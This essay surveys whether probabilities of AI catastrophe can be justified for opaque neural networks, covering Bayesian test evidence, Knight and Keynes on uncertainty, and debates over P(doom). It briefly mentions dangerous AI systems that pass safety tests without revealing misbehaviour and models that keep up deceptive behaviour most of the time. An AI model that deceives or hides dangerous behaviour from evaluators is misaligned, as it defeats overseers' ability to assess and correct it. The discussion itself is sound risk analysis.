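# Can catastrophic-risk probabilities be estimated for systems whose internals cannot be inspected?

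## What "likelihood" means, and what it is to be unable to look inside

Catastrophic-risk estimation means putting a probability on a disaster before it happens. Engineers have done this for nuclear power plants since the 1970s. More recently, researchers, forecasters and regulators have tried to do it for artificial intelligence, which is hard for two reasons. The disasters people fear most from AI, such as the death of a large part of humanity, have never occurred, so there is no past frequency to measure. The most capable AI systems are also large neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on billions of numbers that an automatic process has tuned and that no engineer can read like a wiring diagram. Researchers disagree about whether any probability given in this situation can be justified or is only a guess.

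Some of the disagreement comes from the word "likelihood", which has one meaning in risk assessment and another in statistics.

### The probability of harm

Safety engineers usually treat risk as a combination of how probable a harm is and how bad it would be. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, a 2025 review, traces one influential version to Kaplan and Garrick, who in 1981 described a risk by a scenario, its likelihood, and its consequences. The European Union's AI Act also defines risk as a combination of the probability and severity of harm. Likelihood in this sense, or risk likelihood, is the probability that the harmful event occurs.

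The Act does not specify how to combine the two. Gasiola, Cen and Zufall (2026), in *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act*, start with the most familiar method, which is to multiply and add:

Expected risk = Σ P(E) × s(E)

Here E ranges over the possible harmful events, P(E) is the probability of each, and s(E) is its severity. If the severity is enormous, a small change in the probability makes a large difference to the result. *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026) cites a study in which a group worried about AI put the chance of an AI-induced existential catastrophe at 25%, and a group of sceptics put it at 0.1%. Two people who agreed on the severity but used different groups' probabilities would calculate expected risks that differ by a factor of 250.

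People have to agree on the event before they argue over its probability. Gasiola and colleagues give the example of a forecast with a 40% chance of rain. It might mean that it rains at some point on 40% of days like this one, or that it will rain for about 40% of today, in which case some rain is nearly certain. AI systems raise the same problem on a larger scale. Suppose a system causes harm in one interaction out of a million, and the interactions are independent. The chance of harm in the next interaction is negligible, but the chance of at least one harm is about 63% over a million interactions and above 99.9% over ten million.

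So one thing to estimate is a particular system's failure rate in a stated use, meaning how often this model, with these safeguards and these users, does a specified harmful thing. The use has to be stated because a chatbot's failure rate when answering customers' questions is little help in estimating how often the same model would fail with control of a company's bank account. *CENTRY* (2026), which proposes a statistical model for tracking AI risk over time, stresses that risk is not a fixed property of the model alone and can change with the data, the computing resources or the conditions of deployment.

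The other target is the chance of a civilisation-wide catastrophe from AI, which people often call P(doom). *The problem with P(doom)* (Harford, 2026) quotes Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at the AI company Anthropic, who puts the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade above 10%. It also reports on a project in which AI systems make the forecasts. They put the chance that AI kills roughly a billion people below 0.5% by 2030 and below 5% by 2050. These figures conflict even though the events and deadlines differ. If AI kills everyone within ten years, it will have killed at least a billion people by 2050, so a consistent forecaster must consider a billion deaths by 2050 at least as likely as extinction within a decade.

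A failure rate cannot be converted into P(doom) by multiplication alone, because a civilisation-wide catastrophe could come from systems that do not exist yet, used by people whom no test covers, and its size would depend on how governments and companies responded. A failure rate at least describes something that testers can repeat many times. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) notes that assessors may have to rely on structured expert judgement for rare and severe harms, where historical data are sparse or absent, and that how to use such judgement properly for the most advanced AI remains underexplored.

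### The probability of the evidence

In statistics, a likelihood is the probability of the observed data if a given hypothesis is true, written P(D|H). A risk assessor usually wants P(H|D), the probability of the hypothesis given the data.

The likelihood of a hypothesis can differ greatly from its probability given the evidence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes' Theorem* (2003) illustrates this with American death rates in 2000. About 57% of those who died that year were 75 or older, but only about 8% of people aged 75 or older died. If the hypothesis is that a certain person died, and the evidence is that the person was at least 75, then the likelihood is 57% and the probability of the hypothesis given the evidence is 8%.

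The statistician Ronald Fisher chose the word "likelihood". *What did Fisher mean by "inverse probability" in 1912–1922?* (Edwards, 1997) dates his definition to 1921. In *On the Mathematical Foundations of Theoretical Statistics* (1922), Fisher warned that likelihood was "not here used loosely as a synonym of probability". One difference is that the likelihoods of rival hypotheses need not add up to one. If a safe system would pass a test with probability 1 and a dangerous system with probability 0.9, the two likelihoods after a pass add up to 1.9. Fisher also held that a sample by itself can never give the probability of a hypothesis, only a comparison of how probable the sample is under each rival hypothesis.

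To turn that comparison into a probability, an assessor needs a starting point. This is the prior, the probability of the hypothesis before taking the evidence into account. The probability afterwards is the posterior. Bayes' theorem connects them, and it is easiest to use with odds, meaning the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false:

Posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

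The likelihood ratio is P(D|H) divided by P(D|not H), or how many times more probable the evidence D is if the hypothesis H is true than if it is false.

Suppose an AI system has a 10% prior probability of being dangerous, so the prior odds are 1 to 9. It then passes a safety test that safe systems always pass and dangerous ones pass one time in ten. The likelihood ratio of a pass is 1/10, so the odds fall to 1 to 90, and the posterior probability is 1/91, or about 1.1%. Counting gives the same answer. Among 100 such systems, ten are dangerous and 90 are safe. One dangerous system and all 90 safe ones pass, so one in 91 of the systems that passed is dangerous.

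Now suppose dangerous systems always pass too, perhaps because the test never creates the conditions in which they misbehave. All 100 systems pass, including the ten dangerous ones, so the probability that a system that passes is dangerous stays at 10%.

| Chance that a dangerous system passes | Likelihood ratio of a pass | Probability of danger after a pass |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 | 10% |
| 50% | 1/2 | 5.3% |
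| 10% | 1/10 | 1.1% |
| 1% | 1/100 | 0.11% |

*Starting from a prior of 10%, with a test that safe systems always pass.*

Likelihood ratios from independent tests multiply, so two passes with a ratio of 1/10 each are as strong evidence as one pass with a ratio of 1/100. A thousand passes with a ratio of 1 provide no evidence, because their product is still 1.

People in this dispute argue about the likelihood of a risk, but only evidence with a likelihood ratio other than 1 gives them a reason to revise their estimates. Without such evidence, someone who starts at 25% and someone who starts at 0.1% will stay there. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, published in the newsletter AI as Normal Technology, argues that little evidence exists that could change anyone's mind about human extinction from AI, so forecasts of it mostly reflect the priors people arrived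 with. It cites a 2022 tournament in which forecasters and AI experts spent months trying to persuade one another, and few changed their views. That result fits the argument but doesn't prove it, because people would also keep their views if good evidence existed and they disagreed about its likelihood ratio.

Such disagreement is easy to imagine, because the likelihoods also have to be estimated. Doctors know how often a medical test detects a disease because other doctors have tried it on patients who certainly had it. Nobody has a set of AI systems that would certainly have caused a catastrophe, so nobody can measure how often such systems pass a safety test. The one-in-ten pass rate in the example was an assumption that someone would have to defend in a real assessment.

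According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inductive Logic*, two hypotheses differ in empirical content only if some possible observation is more probable under one than under the other. The hypotheses that a system is safe and that it is dangerous meet this condition, because a dangerous system would sooner or later do harm. But if harm is the only observation whose probability differs between them, the evidence comes too late to be useful.

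### Three ways of being unable to look inside

An assessor who could read a system's workings might be able to predict its behaviour without first observing it. For example, an engineer can calculate the load at which a bridge will fail from its drawings and materials. A system is uninspectable if nobody can predict its behaviour in this way, either because its workings are hidden or because nobody can interpret them. An assessor then has only black-box evidence, which consists of the system's inputs and outputs.

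Sometimes outsiders can't inspect a model because its developer withholds access. A company may let outside testers send requests to its model and read the replies, but not share the model's weights, the numbers that determine how a neural network turns an input into an output. A contract or a law could quickly remove this obstacle.

People who have the weights but cannot interpret them face a different obstacle. They can copy the network, run it and follow every multiplication it performs, but they lack a description of those multiplications from which they could predict what the network will do in a situation nobody has tried.

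Researchers may also understand only part of a network, but well enough to predict some of its behaviour. How much this helps depends on whether any dangerous behaviour would come from that part.

The same model can be uninspectable in different ways to different people. A regulator may have no access to a model's weights, while the developer has all of them but cannot interpret them. If the regulator gains access, it will still be unable to interpret them, like the developer.

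The usual problem with trained neural networks is that people can read their weights but not interpret them, because of how developers train them. A developer starts with random weights and runs the network on a very large number of examples. After each batch, an algorithm calculates how a small change in each weight would have improved the output, and adjusts all the weights slightly in that direction. Nobody decides, or needs to know, what any particular weight is for. *Argument for AI x-risk from powerful black boxes* (Grace, Young and Hart, 2024) contrasts this with most earlier technology, which people built largely by understanding the mechanisms involved. It also gives drug development as a counterexample, since trial and error has often succeeded there with little grasp of how a drug works. The comparison gives only limited support to black-box evidence, because a drug trial is informative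 when its patients resemble those who will take the drug later, and an AI system may meet situations after release that its testers never thought of.

### Chance and ignorance

Wilson, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation*, give two reasons why nobody can perfectly predict what current AI models will do. The models are opaque, and they are non-deterministic, so the same request can produce different answers. Opacity corresponds to epistemic uncertainty, which comes from a lack of knowledge and which people can reduce by learning more. Non-determinism corresponds to aleatory uncertainty, which comes from chance in the process itself and would remain even if people understood the models completely.

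Lohn illustrates the difference between chance and ignorance with a six-sided die. Someone has seen only three of its faces, one with a star and two blank. The result of a roll depends on chance, but the person is also ignorant of what is on the other three faces, which turning the die over would reveal. Until then, the probability of rolling a star could be anything from one in six to four in six.

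For a single system in a stated use, both aleatory and epistemic uncertainty matter. If testers knew that a model failed in exactly one run out of a thousand, their remaining uncertainty about the next run would be aleatory. If they cannot tell whether the rate is one in a thousand or one in a million, their uncertainty about the rate is epistemic, and more runs might settle it. For a civilisation-wide catastrophe, most of the uncertainty is epistemic. Lohn mentions evidence that models keep up a deceptive behaviour 85% of the time, which is a measured frequency. Experts do not know when a model would begin to deceive anyone or how society would respond, and no frequency yet describes either.

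People who agree on all of this still disagree about what to report when their uncertainty comes mostly from ignorance. Sceptics hold that no existing probability of AI catastrophe is justified, because none comes from a validated method and no past events are similar enough to supply a frequency. AI as Normal Technology's *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy*, a 2026 reissue of the earlier essay, takes this position. Bayesians reply that people always know something relevant, and that a single probability is the clearest way to express what they conclude from it, even for an event that can happen only once. *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities*, on the blog Astral Codex Ten, makes this argument. Others, including Lohn, want assessors to give a range, or to state separately how strongly the evidence supports a catastrophe and how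 far it leaves one possible, so that readers can see how much the assessors don't know.

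## The view that no justified probability exists

Economists were debating uncertainties that can't be assigned probabilities long before AI was a concern. In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (1921), Frank Knight tried to explain why competition doesn't reduce every firm's profit to zero. He reasoned that if business owners knew the probability of every outcome, they could average their losses over many ventures and treat them as an ordinary cost, which would leave no profit. He concluded that profit exists because business owners can't assign probabilities to everything they are uncertain about.

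Knight described three ways of reaching a probability. A person can calculate the probabilities for a perfect die without throwing it, because all six faces are equally likely. An insurer who wants the probability of a fire has to count past fires in similar buildings. A manufacturer deciding whether to enlarge a factory can only estimate the probability of success, because the decision is too unlike any other for past results to be a guide. Knight proposed the word "risk" for uncertainty that people can measure and "uncertainty" for the kind they can't.

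Knight thought the difference between risk and uncertainty was very important, but he also called it "a matter of degree only" and doubted that any judgement lacks every basis for comparison. He added that business people usually judge how likely their own estimate is to be right, and that this confidence affects what they do as much as the estimate does. Some opponents of P(doom) nevertheless take him to have drawn a sharp line, and Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong*, an essay against such estimates, describes risk and uncertainty as different in kind.

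The British economist John Maynard Keynes went further in *A Treatise on Probability* (1921). He saw probability as a logical relation between evidence and a conclusion, and argued that it often has no numerical value. A thunderstorm lowers a walker's chance of getting home alive, but not by any definite amount. Sometimes nobody can even say which of two things is more probable. Keynes held that if the barometer is high but the clouds are black, rain may be neither more likely than not, nor less likely, nor equally likely, and the walker may as well decide on a whim whether to take an umbrella.

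Keynes meant that no correct number exists, not that people are too ignorant to find it. Statistics on deaths by lightning would give the walker a new probability, but they would not reveal what the old one had been. He also discussed a lawsuit by a woman who had been wrongly denied the chance to compete, as one of 50 finalists, for 12 prizes. A court could value her chance at 12 in 50 only by ignoring that she had come first in her district, which improved her chance by an amount nobody could state.

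In *The General Theory of Employment*, a 1937 article, Keynes gave further examples, including the prospect of a European war and the price of copper 20 years ahead. He wrote of such things, "We simply do not know." He added that people must act anyway, so they behave as if they had weighted each prospect by its probability.

Ramsey (1922), a Cambridge mathematician and philosopher, replied that Keynes had exaggerated the difficulty of assigning numbers to probabilities. He thought this was partly because Keynes assumed a probability relation between any two consistent propositions, even ones as unrelated as "My carpet is blue" and "Napoleon was a great general". The lack of a number for such a pair shows little about cases where one proposition is evidence for the other. This reply doesn't answer the umbrella example, though, because the barometer and the clouds are both evidence about rain.

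### Narayanan and Kapoor's three-part argument

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a similar case about AI. In their 2024 essay for AI as Normal Technology, they argue that a forecaster has only three ways to convince a sceptic of a probability of human extinction from AI: pointing to past cases, deducing the probability from a theory, or relying on personal judgement. They think all three fail.

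To estimate a probability from past cases, a forecaster needs a reference class, a set of cases similar enough to the new one that the outcome's frequency among them can serve as its probability. Car insurers have good reference classes. Their estimate of a driver's risk might change by 20% depending on which other drivers they use for comparison, which is accurate enough for their business. Choosing a reference class is harder for political events. When people wondered in 2015 whether Greece would leave the euro, the forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock suggested comparing it with failed negotiations, with countries leaving international agreements, or with forced changes of currency.

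To estimate the probability of extinction from AI, forecasters have tried using animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents with mass deaths as reference classes. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that none of these shows how likely people are to build superintelligent AI or lose control of it, which are the main uncertainties. Cosmos Institute notes that the philosopher Alan Hájek has argued that choosing a reference class is a problem for every interpretation of probability, including those that treat it as a personal degree of belief. A forecaster who classes AI extinction as a new technology going wrong will reach a different number from one who classes it as the arrival of a new kind of intelligence, and no rule determines which class is right.

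Defenders of forecasting answer that many dangers lack a clean reference class. Only one war has involved nuclear weapons, yet governments still have to judge whether a particular move would make another nuclear attack more likely. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves accept that uniqueness is a matter of degree. People can reason about events with few precedents, but it doesn't follow that the resulting probabilities deserve trust. If estimates differ by a factor of a thousand depending on the reference class, the choice of class largely determines the estimate.

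A good theory can make up for a lack of historical data. The essay's example is a story in which Sherlock Holmes says that his chance of catching a suspect that night is exactly two-thirds. Holmes has worked out that the suspect is searching for a jewel hidden in one of six busts of Napoleon. Neither man knows which bust it is, but the suspect's behaviour is otherwise predictable, so Holmes only has to count possibilities. The example fits a condition that the philosopher C. D. Broad drew from Keynes's *Treatise*. According to Broad (1922), people can measure a probability only if they can divide the possibilities into a complete set of equally probable, mutually exclusive alternatives, which they rarely can outside games of chance.

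Narayanan and Kapoor make an exception for asteroids. Scientists have observed thousands of small impacts and can model how impacts become rarer with size, so they can extrapolate to sizes that nobody has observed. They also use data from nuclear weapons tests and some physics to help calculate how large an impact would have to be to darken the sky with dust and make agriculture collapse. Together these calculations give a probability for a catastrophe with no precedent in human history.

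The same kind of extrapolation is much less reliable outside physics. The blogger titotal, in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, tried it with a catalogue of more than 13,000 terrorist attacks, in which deadlier attacks become rarer in a regular way. If the trend continued up to an attack that killed everyone, the chance of one in the next 50 years would be three in a billion. But the data cover only three orders of magnitude of deaths, and the extrapolation adds seven more. A very slight downward curve in the trend would make the estimate at least 1,000 times smaller, so titotal advises against taking it very seriously.

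Narayanan and Kapoor argue that the unknowns with AI concern technological progress and governance, which nobody knows how to model mathematically. Some researchers have estimated how much computing power human-level AI would need by assuming it would need about as much as a human brain. Narayanan and Kapoor call such assumptions far weaker than those behind the asteroid estimates, and note that these assumptions do not address loss of control.

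However, as titotal points out, scientists can estimate how often a very large asteroid will arrive, but they have no reliable way to estimate whether people would manage to deflect it. They can justify only a probability of impact if nobody intervenes. A commenter on the essay argued that AI has no such baseline, since without human activity there would be no AI and no risk. Companies also try to make their systems controllable as part of making them useful, so a forecaster can't easily imagine AI progress without any safety work.

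Without past cases or a theory, forecasters have only their own judgement. Narayanan and Kapoor ask readers to imagine the two of them predicting an 80% chance that aliens will land on Earth within ten years. Nobody would believe the number without evidence, and they think the same standard should apply to AI forecasts. Some people who worry about AI partly agree. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a survey of dangers from AI, states that there is no standardised method for calculating P(doom) and that each estimate reflects one person's assessment.

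A good record could give people a reason to trust a forecaster who can't explain how they reached a probability. Narayanan and Kapoor object that skill at predicting elections is little evidence of skill at predicting extinction, and that people could hardly tell, even from a long record, whether a forecaster exaggerates very small probabilities. They imagine two forecasters who answer different sets of questions, with true probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 100%. One always gives the true probability. The other does the same, except when the true probability is below 1%, and then gives 1%. For a 95% chance that the better forecaster gets the better score, they would need about a hundred million questions under the logarithmic score, a common way of grading forecasts, and about a trillion under another, the Brier score.

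These numbers are so large partly because the two forecasters answer different questions. They do equally well on nearly all of them, so luck outweighs the small difference between them. If they answered the same questions, roughly 100,000 would be enough under the logarithmic score. Exaggeration would be even easier to notice if all the questions were about rare events. Someone who gave a 1% probability to each of 1,000 independent events would expect about ten to happen, but if the true probability of each were one in a million, almost certainly none would. A record can therefore expose exaggerated fears of rare events, provided that there are many similar events to check. There are none for extinction, so the objection again depends on the missing reference class.

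Cosmos Institute adds that no outcome could show a P(doom) of 30% to be wrong. If AI goes well, the forecaster can point to the other 70%, and if it goes badly, to the 30%. Defenders of forecasting reply that numbers are clearer than words such as "unlikely", which readers interpret very differently, and that people can track how a number changes as evidence arrives. They also argue that forecasts of nearer events make disagreements easier to test.

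Suppose Ana puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 10%, and the chance that an AI-assisted cyberattack shuts down a country's power grid within the next few years at 80%. Ben puts the catastrophe at 0.1% and the attack at 1%. If the attack happens, it favours Ana's view over Ben's by 80 to 1. Ana's probability of catastrophe could then be at most 12.5% (10% divided by 80%), and Ben's at most 10% (0.1% divided by 1%). Ana and Ben can therefore test some of what their probabilities imply before any catastrophe. A sceptic can still reply that being right about cyberattacks is weak evidence of being right about catastrophe.

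Narayanan and Kapoor criticise forecasts of AI extinction, but object only to their use as a basis for public policy. They have no problem with such forecasting as academic work, and they accept that the results may help companies and other private decision-makers. In the preface added to AI as Normal Technology in 2026, they write that putting numbers on forecasts is generally good, and mention that Narayanan advises a project that collects experts' forecasts about AI. They also favour forecasting milestones, such as AI's effects on the economy, because forecasters can build up a track record on those.

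Proponents of this view argue partly on political grounds. They say a state shouldn't limit people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject, so a government that restricts AI has to be able to explain the probability it relied on. A number can be someone's honest best judgement and still fail this test. Much of the disagreement with Bayesians is therefore about what "justified" should mean. A Bayesian can accept that a forecast wouldn't persuade every reasonable citizen and still think it is the right number for the forecaster to use.

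### Whether the argument depends on opacity

Some sceptics rely on a fact that the argument so far has not used, which is that nobody can interpret a neural network's weights. *Why They Disagree* (2025), which breaks speakers' arguments about AI risk into chains of reasoning, records the claim that a valid probability needs both earlier occurrences and known mechanisms. If catastrophes have no history, only the mechanism is left to reason from. An engineer who could interpret a network might deduce its behaviour, but if nobody can interpret it, the mechanism can't be used either.

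Opacity alone does not rule out a probability. Knight considers a die that may be loaded, thrown by people who can't see inside it and don't know how it was made. After enough throws, a mathematician can calculate how probable it is that the die is loaded. Ignorance of the mechanism matters most when people can't repeat the event and count the results, as with a civilisation-wide catastrophe.

Narayanan and Kapoor attribute the problem with estimating P(doom) to uncertainty about technological progress and governance. Their argument would still hold if researchers could read every existing network perfectly, because researchers still could not inspect systems that don't exist yet or foresee how governments will respond.

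Opacity matters more for estimating a single system's failure rate in a stated use than for estimating P(doom). Much of the uncertainty about the failure rate concerns how the network will behave, which readable weights could reveal. The sceptical argument about P(doom) rests mainly on the unpredictability of people and institutions, so it would also apply to a perfectly transparent technology of similar importance. The argument about a particular model does depend on opacity, but anyone making it must also account for the evidence from testing.

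### The growth of knowledge

Followers of the philosopher Karl Popper have a more general objection. Popper argued against what he called historicism, the belief that people can discover where history is heading. Mises Wire summarises his argument in three steps:

1. The growth of human knowledge influences the course of history.
2. Nobody can predict by rational methods how knowledge will grow.
3. So nobody can predict the course of history.

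The argument depends mostly on its second step. Someone who could predict a discovery in full detail would already have made it. Popper also thought that nobody could predict the future of a unique process just by watching it. In a passage that Farnam Street reproduces, he remarks that even the most careful observation of a single caterpillar won't help anyone predict that it will become a butterfly.

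Later defenders of Popper's approach, known as critical rationalism, include the physicist David Deutsch and the researchers Vaden Masrani and Ben Chugg, who reject probabilities for outcomes that depend on future knowledge. Whether AI causes a catastrophe will depend on ideas that nobody has had yet about how to build more powerful systems and how to control them. A forecaster would have to list the possibilities before dividing probability among them, and nobody can list ideas that don't exist yet, even with better data about today's AI.

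Cosmos Institute also argues that a forecaster can move a P(doom) from 5% to 7.5% by changing the explanation behind it, say from deceptive AI systems to competition over resources, and no record will contradict either number. By contrast, in 1662 the London merchant John Graunt used parish death records to work out that about 36 of every 100 children born in the city died before they were six. If he had doubled that figure, the records would have shown that he was wrong.

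One reply to Popper is that people can sometimes predict that knowledge will grow without predicting its content. Researchers found that language models became more accurate in a regular way as developers used more computing power to train them, and Cosmos Institute praises those who bet on this trend before the evidence was in. They didn't need to know how the later models would work. A second reply is that Popper's argument concerns prediction, and a probability is a weaker claim. A doctor who can't predict which patients will recover may still know that about half of them will. The critical rationalist can answer that the doctor has seen many patients, whereas nobody has seen many civilisations develop advanced AI.

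The objection may also rule out too much. If unpredictable discoveries made estimates worthless, pandemic estimates would be worthless too, because deaths in the next pandemic will depend partly on vaccines and treatments that nobody has invented yet. Yet Narayanan and Kapoor accept calculations of expected harm for biological risks. *A big-tent or small-tent AI safety movement?*, published in AI as Normal Technology, cites a 2019 report that warned of a pathogen killing 50 to 80 million people and put the cost of adequate preparation at one or two dollars per person per year in most countries. They treat the failure to act on such warnings as a serious mistake. A sceptic who accepts pandemic estimates but rejects P(doom) has to argue instead that pandemic estimates rest on better evidence, since pandemics have happened many times.

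### Whether a sceptic can call the risk low

If no probability of an AI catastrophe is justified, then a low probability isn't justified either. Narayanan and Kapoor write that restricting AI development is unnecessary and would probably increase the danger of extinction. A reader replied that people who consider the forecasts unreliable can't be confident of that, and that if policies should help even when the risk is negligible, they should also help when it is high. Narayanan and Kapoor would probably appeal to the burden of proof. They consider only why forecasters might exaggerate the risk, on the grounds that people use high estimates to justify limiting freedom.

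In *AI Survival Stories*, the philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne put the burden of proof on people who dismiss the risk. They identify four main ways humanity could survive the next few thousand years of AI. Scientific obstacles could stop AI from becoming extremely powerful, or the world could ban the research. If neither happened, powerful systems might have goals that keep them from destroying humanity, or people might reliably detect and disable the dangerous ones. Each way has its own difficulties, and the philosophers argue that dismissing the risk requires unreasonable confidence that at least one will work.

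If each of the four had an even chance of succeeding after the earlier ones had failed, the chance that all four fail would be 1 in 16, or about 6%. To bring that below one in a thousand, each would need a more than 82% chance of succeeding. A sceptic who refuses to accept any of these percentages has no basis for saying that the chance of all four failing is small.

Wide disagreement among experts doesn't show that the risk is small. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) notes that the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun assess the risk so differently that at least one of them must be fundamentally wrong, and suggests that such ignorance might call for more drastic steps.

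Ignorance doesn't justify a high number, though. titotal imagines Ed, who knows nothing about volcanoes and is asked whether the Yellowstone supervolcano will have a giant eruption in the next 50 years. Ed thinks it would be arrogant to be 99% sure it won't, so he says 5%. The best scientific estimate is about 1 in 14,000, which makes his answer about 700 times too high. Someone who picks 5% for AI because it sounds uncertain enough could be making the same mistake, and nobody would find out without a scientific estimate to compare it with.

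Some sceptics judge the risk low by examining particular routes to disaster. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* calls many extinction scenarios far-fetched and argues for more attention to how people could use AI to cause catastrophes short of extinction. It discusses a 2025 study by the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, which concluded that AI could not cause extinction through nuclear war because too few usable warheads exist. This kind of argument can rule out a particular route without estimating an overall probability, but it can't rule out routes that nobody has thought of.

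Some critics of P(doom) think the danger is great. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky expects AI to kill everyone unless governments stop its development, yet according to *Yudkowsky on "Don't use p(doom)"*, he has long wanted people to stop exchanging P(doom) estimates. He would rather they say what minimum policy they think would prevent extinction.

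## The Bayesian view that a prior always gives an answer

Keynes's walker still has to decide whether to take the umbrella, and Ramsey came to think that such decisions show how strongly a person believes something. In "Truth and Probability", an essay he wrote in 1926, he imagined reaching a crossroads and thinking, without being sure, that one road was right. He sets off along it, then sees someone across the fields whom he could ask. If he is almost certain of the road, he won't go far out of his way. The less certain he is, the further he will go. Ramsey turned this into a formula:

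Degree of belief = 1 − (cost of the longest detour he would make) / (cost of taking the wrong road)

If the wrong road would be ten times as bad as the longest detour he would make, he is 90% confident in his choice.

Bayesians follow Ramsey in treating a probability as a degree of belief. They think one is always available, because people always have to act on what they believe. A government deciding whether to allow an AI system's release has to treat the danger as large or small, even if no such system has ever caused a catastrophe and nobody can interpret its weights. Bayesians would rather the government state the probability it is acting on.

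### How bets constrain beliefs

If probabilities are only opinions, people may suspect that they are arbitrary. The online explainer *Understanding Subjective Probabilities* describes a familiar exchange in which Alice says something is 20% likely and Bob replies that she just made the number up.

Ramsey and the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti answered that people can't choose all their probabilities freely, because an opponent could exploit some combinations. Suppose Alice thinks there is a 10% chance that an AI system is dangerous and an 80% chance that it isn't. She should then be willing to sell Bob a ticket for £10 that pays £100 if the system is dangerous, and another for £80 that pays £100 if it isn't. If Bob buys both, Alice receives £90 but has to pay him £100 whether or not the system is dangerous, so she is certain to lose £10.

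Philosophers call such a set of bets a Dutch book. Degrees of belief are coherent if nobody can make a Dutch book against them, and to be coherent they must obey the ordinary rules of probability. The philosopher David Lewis extended the argument to learning. If someone plans to revise their beliefs by any rule other than Bayes' theorem, an opponent who knows the plan can guarantee them a loss by offering some bets before the evidence arrives and others after.

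Nobody could collect the winnings from a bet on human extinction, so in 2017 Yudkowsky and the economist Bryan Caplan made a bet that paid one side early. Caplan gave Yudkowsky $100, and Yudkowsky agreed to pay back $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI had not ended the world by 2030. Ignoring interest, Yudkowsky gains on average only if the chance of AI ending the world by then is above 50%. But someone who badly needed $100 in 2017 might have accepted the same terms with a lower estimate, so the bet is only a rough measure of belief.

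The American statistician Leonard Savage started from preferences instead of money in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954). Suppose someone can choose between winning a prize if people land on Mars by 2050 and winning it if a ball drawn from an urn of 100 is red. They choose the Mars landing when 40 of the balls are red, but the urn when 50 are. Their probability of a landing must be between 40% and 50%, and further choices would narrow it down. Savage proved that anyone whose preferences meet certain conditions acts as if they assigned every event a single probability. Many people who prefer ranges to single numbers reject one of these conditions, that the person can compare any two options.

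Coherence allows people to hold very different probabilities. Someone who puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 25% and the chance of avoiding one at 75% is coherent, and so is someone who says 0.1% and 99.9%. De Finetti accepted this. He wrote that "probability does not exist", meaning that there is no true number outside people's minds to discover. The American physicist E. T. Jaynes disagreed. In *Probability Theory: The Logic of Science* (2003), published after his death, he argued that two people with the same information should assign the same probabilities, and he proposed rules for turning information into a prior.

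Some critics doubt that the theorems prove as much as Bayesians think. *Contra Yudkowsky's Ideal Bayesian* argues that none of the theorems Yudkowsky relies on fully covers a situation as complex as the one Einstein faced. It also argues that these theorems often allow non-Bayesian reasoning to be perfectly correct.

### Why ignorance is no excuse

Scott Alexander, the psychiatrist who writes Astral Codex Ten, defends single probabilities mostly by arguing that they are useful. He asks for the probability of heads in three cases: a fair coin, a coin that may be biased towards an unknown side, and an unknown process, perhaps a roulette wheel or an election, with half its outcomes arbitrarily labelled "heads". The answer is 50% each time, although the person answering knows far less in the last case than in the first. Alexander concludes that a probability describes the balance between outcomes,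 not how much anyone knows about them, and that people can ask separately how much evidence lies behind a number.

To show that such numbers aren't arbitrary, Alexander describes Samotsvety, a team of highly successful forecasters. Suppose they put the chance of a president's impeachment at 17%. Events they give a 17% chance happen about 17% of the time, other good forecasters would reach a similar number, and an oil trader who used it would do better than one who used a random number. Alexander thinks it is natural to call such a number the chance of the event. If critics insist that it isn't really a probability, he is willing to call it a "shmrobability" instead. He gives 20% as his own number for AI destroying all humans before 2100.

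The example shows that informal judgement can produce useful probabilities for one-off events. A sceptic can accept that and still doubt the 20%, because Samotsvety earned its reputation on questions that had answers within a few years. Alexander says that people should hold probabilities about AI more lightly than those about politics, but he thinks a probability is still the best way to express a lightly held opinion.

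Scott Alexander also argues that someone who knew nothing about whether AI could destroy the world should say 50%. He thinks most people find that absurd because they do know something. Most technologies don't destroy the world, which suggests a low prior, but AI is more likely to do so than a new way of cracking walnuts. *Contra Scott Alexander on probability*, a 2024 podcast episode that responds to each of his arguments, criticizes this use of 50%.

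### Averaging over an unknown likelihood

A Bayesian can treat an unknown likelihood like an unknown event, by listing the values the likelihood might have, giving each a probability, and averaging over them.

Suppose again that a system has a 10% prior probability of being dangerous, and that safe systems pass every battery of tests. A dangerous system passes each battery with probability s, which is the same for every battery. The assessor has no idea what s is, so they treat every value from 0 to 1 as equally probable.

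If s had a definite value, a dangerous system would pass n batteries in a row with probability sⁿ. Averaging this over all the values from 0 to 1 gives:

P(n passes | dangerous) = ∫₀¹ sⁿ ds = 1/(n + 1)

For ten passes, this is 1/11. The prior odds of danger are 1 to 9, so the posterior odds are 1 to 99, which is exactly a 1% probability that the system is dangerous. If the assessor had known that s was 0.5, a dangerous system would have had a 1 in 1,024 chance of passing all ten batteries, and the posterior would have been about 0.01%.

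| Batteries passed | Probability of danger if s is unknown | Probability of danger if s is 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 10% |
| 1 | 5.3% | 5.3% |
| 3 | 2.7% | 1.4% |
| 10 | 1.0% | 0.011% |
| 30 | 0.36% | about 1 in 10 billion |
| 1,000 | 0.011% | practically zero |

So an assessor who doesn't know s needs about 1,000 passes to become as confident as one who knows s is 0.5 would be after ten.

Each additional pass is weaker evidence of safety because dangerous systems with a low s tend to fail early. A dangerous system that has passed ten batteries is probably one that usually passes, and its chance of passing the next is 11/12, or about 92%. An eleventh pass is therefore almost as probable from a dangerous system as from a safe one. The likelihood ratio is 1/2 for the first pass, 2/3 for the second and 3/4 for the third, and it continues to rise towards 1.

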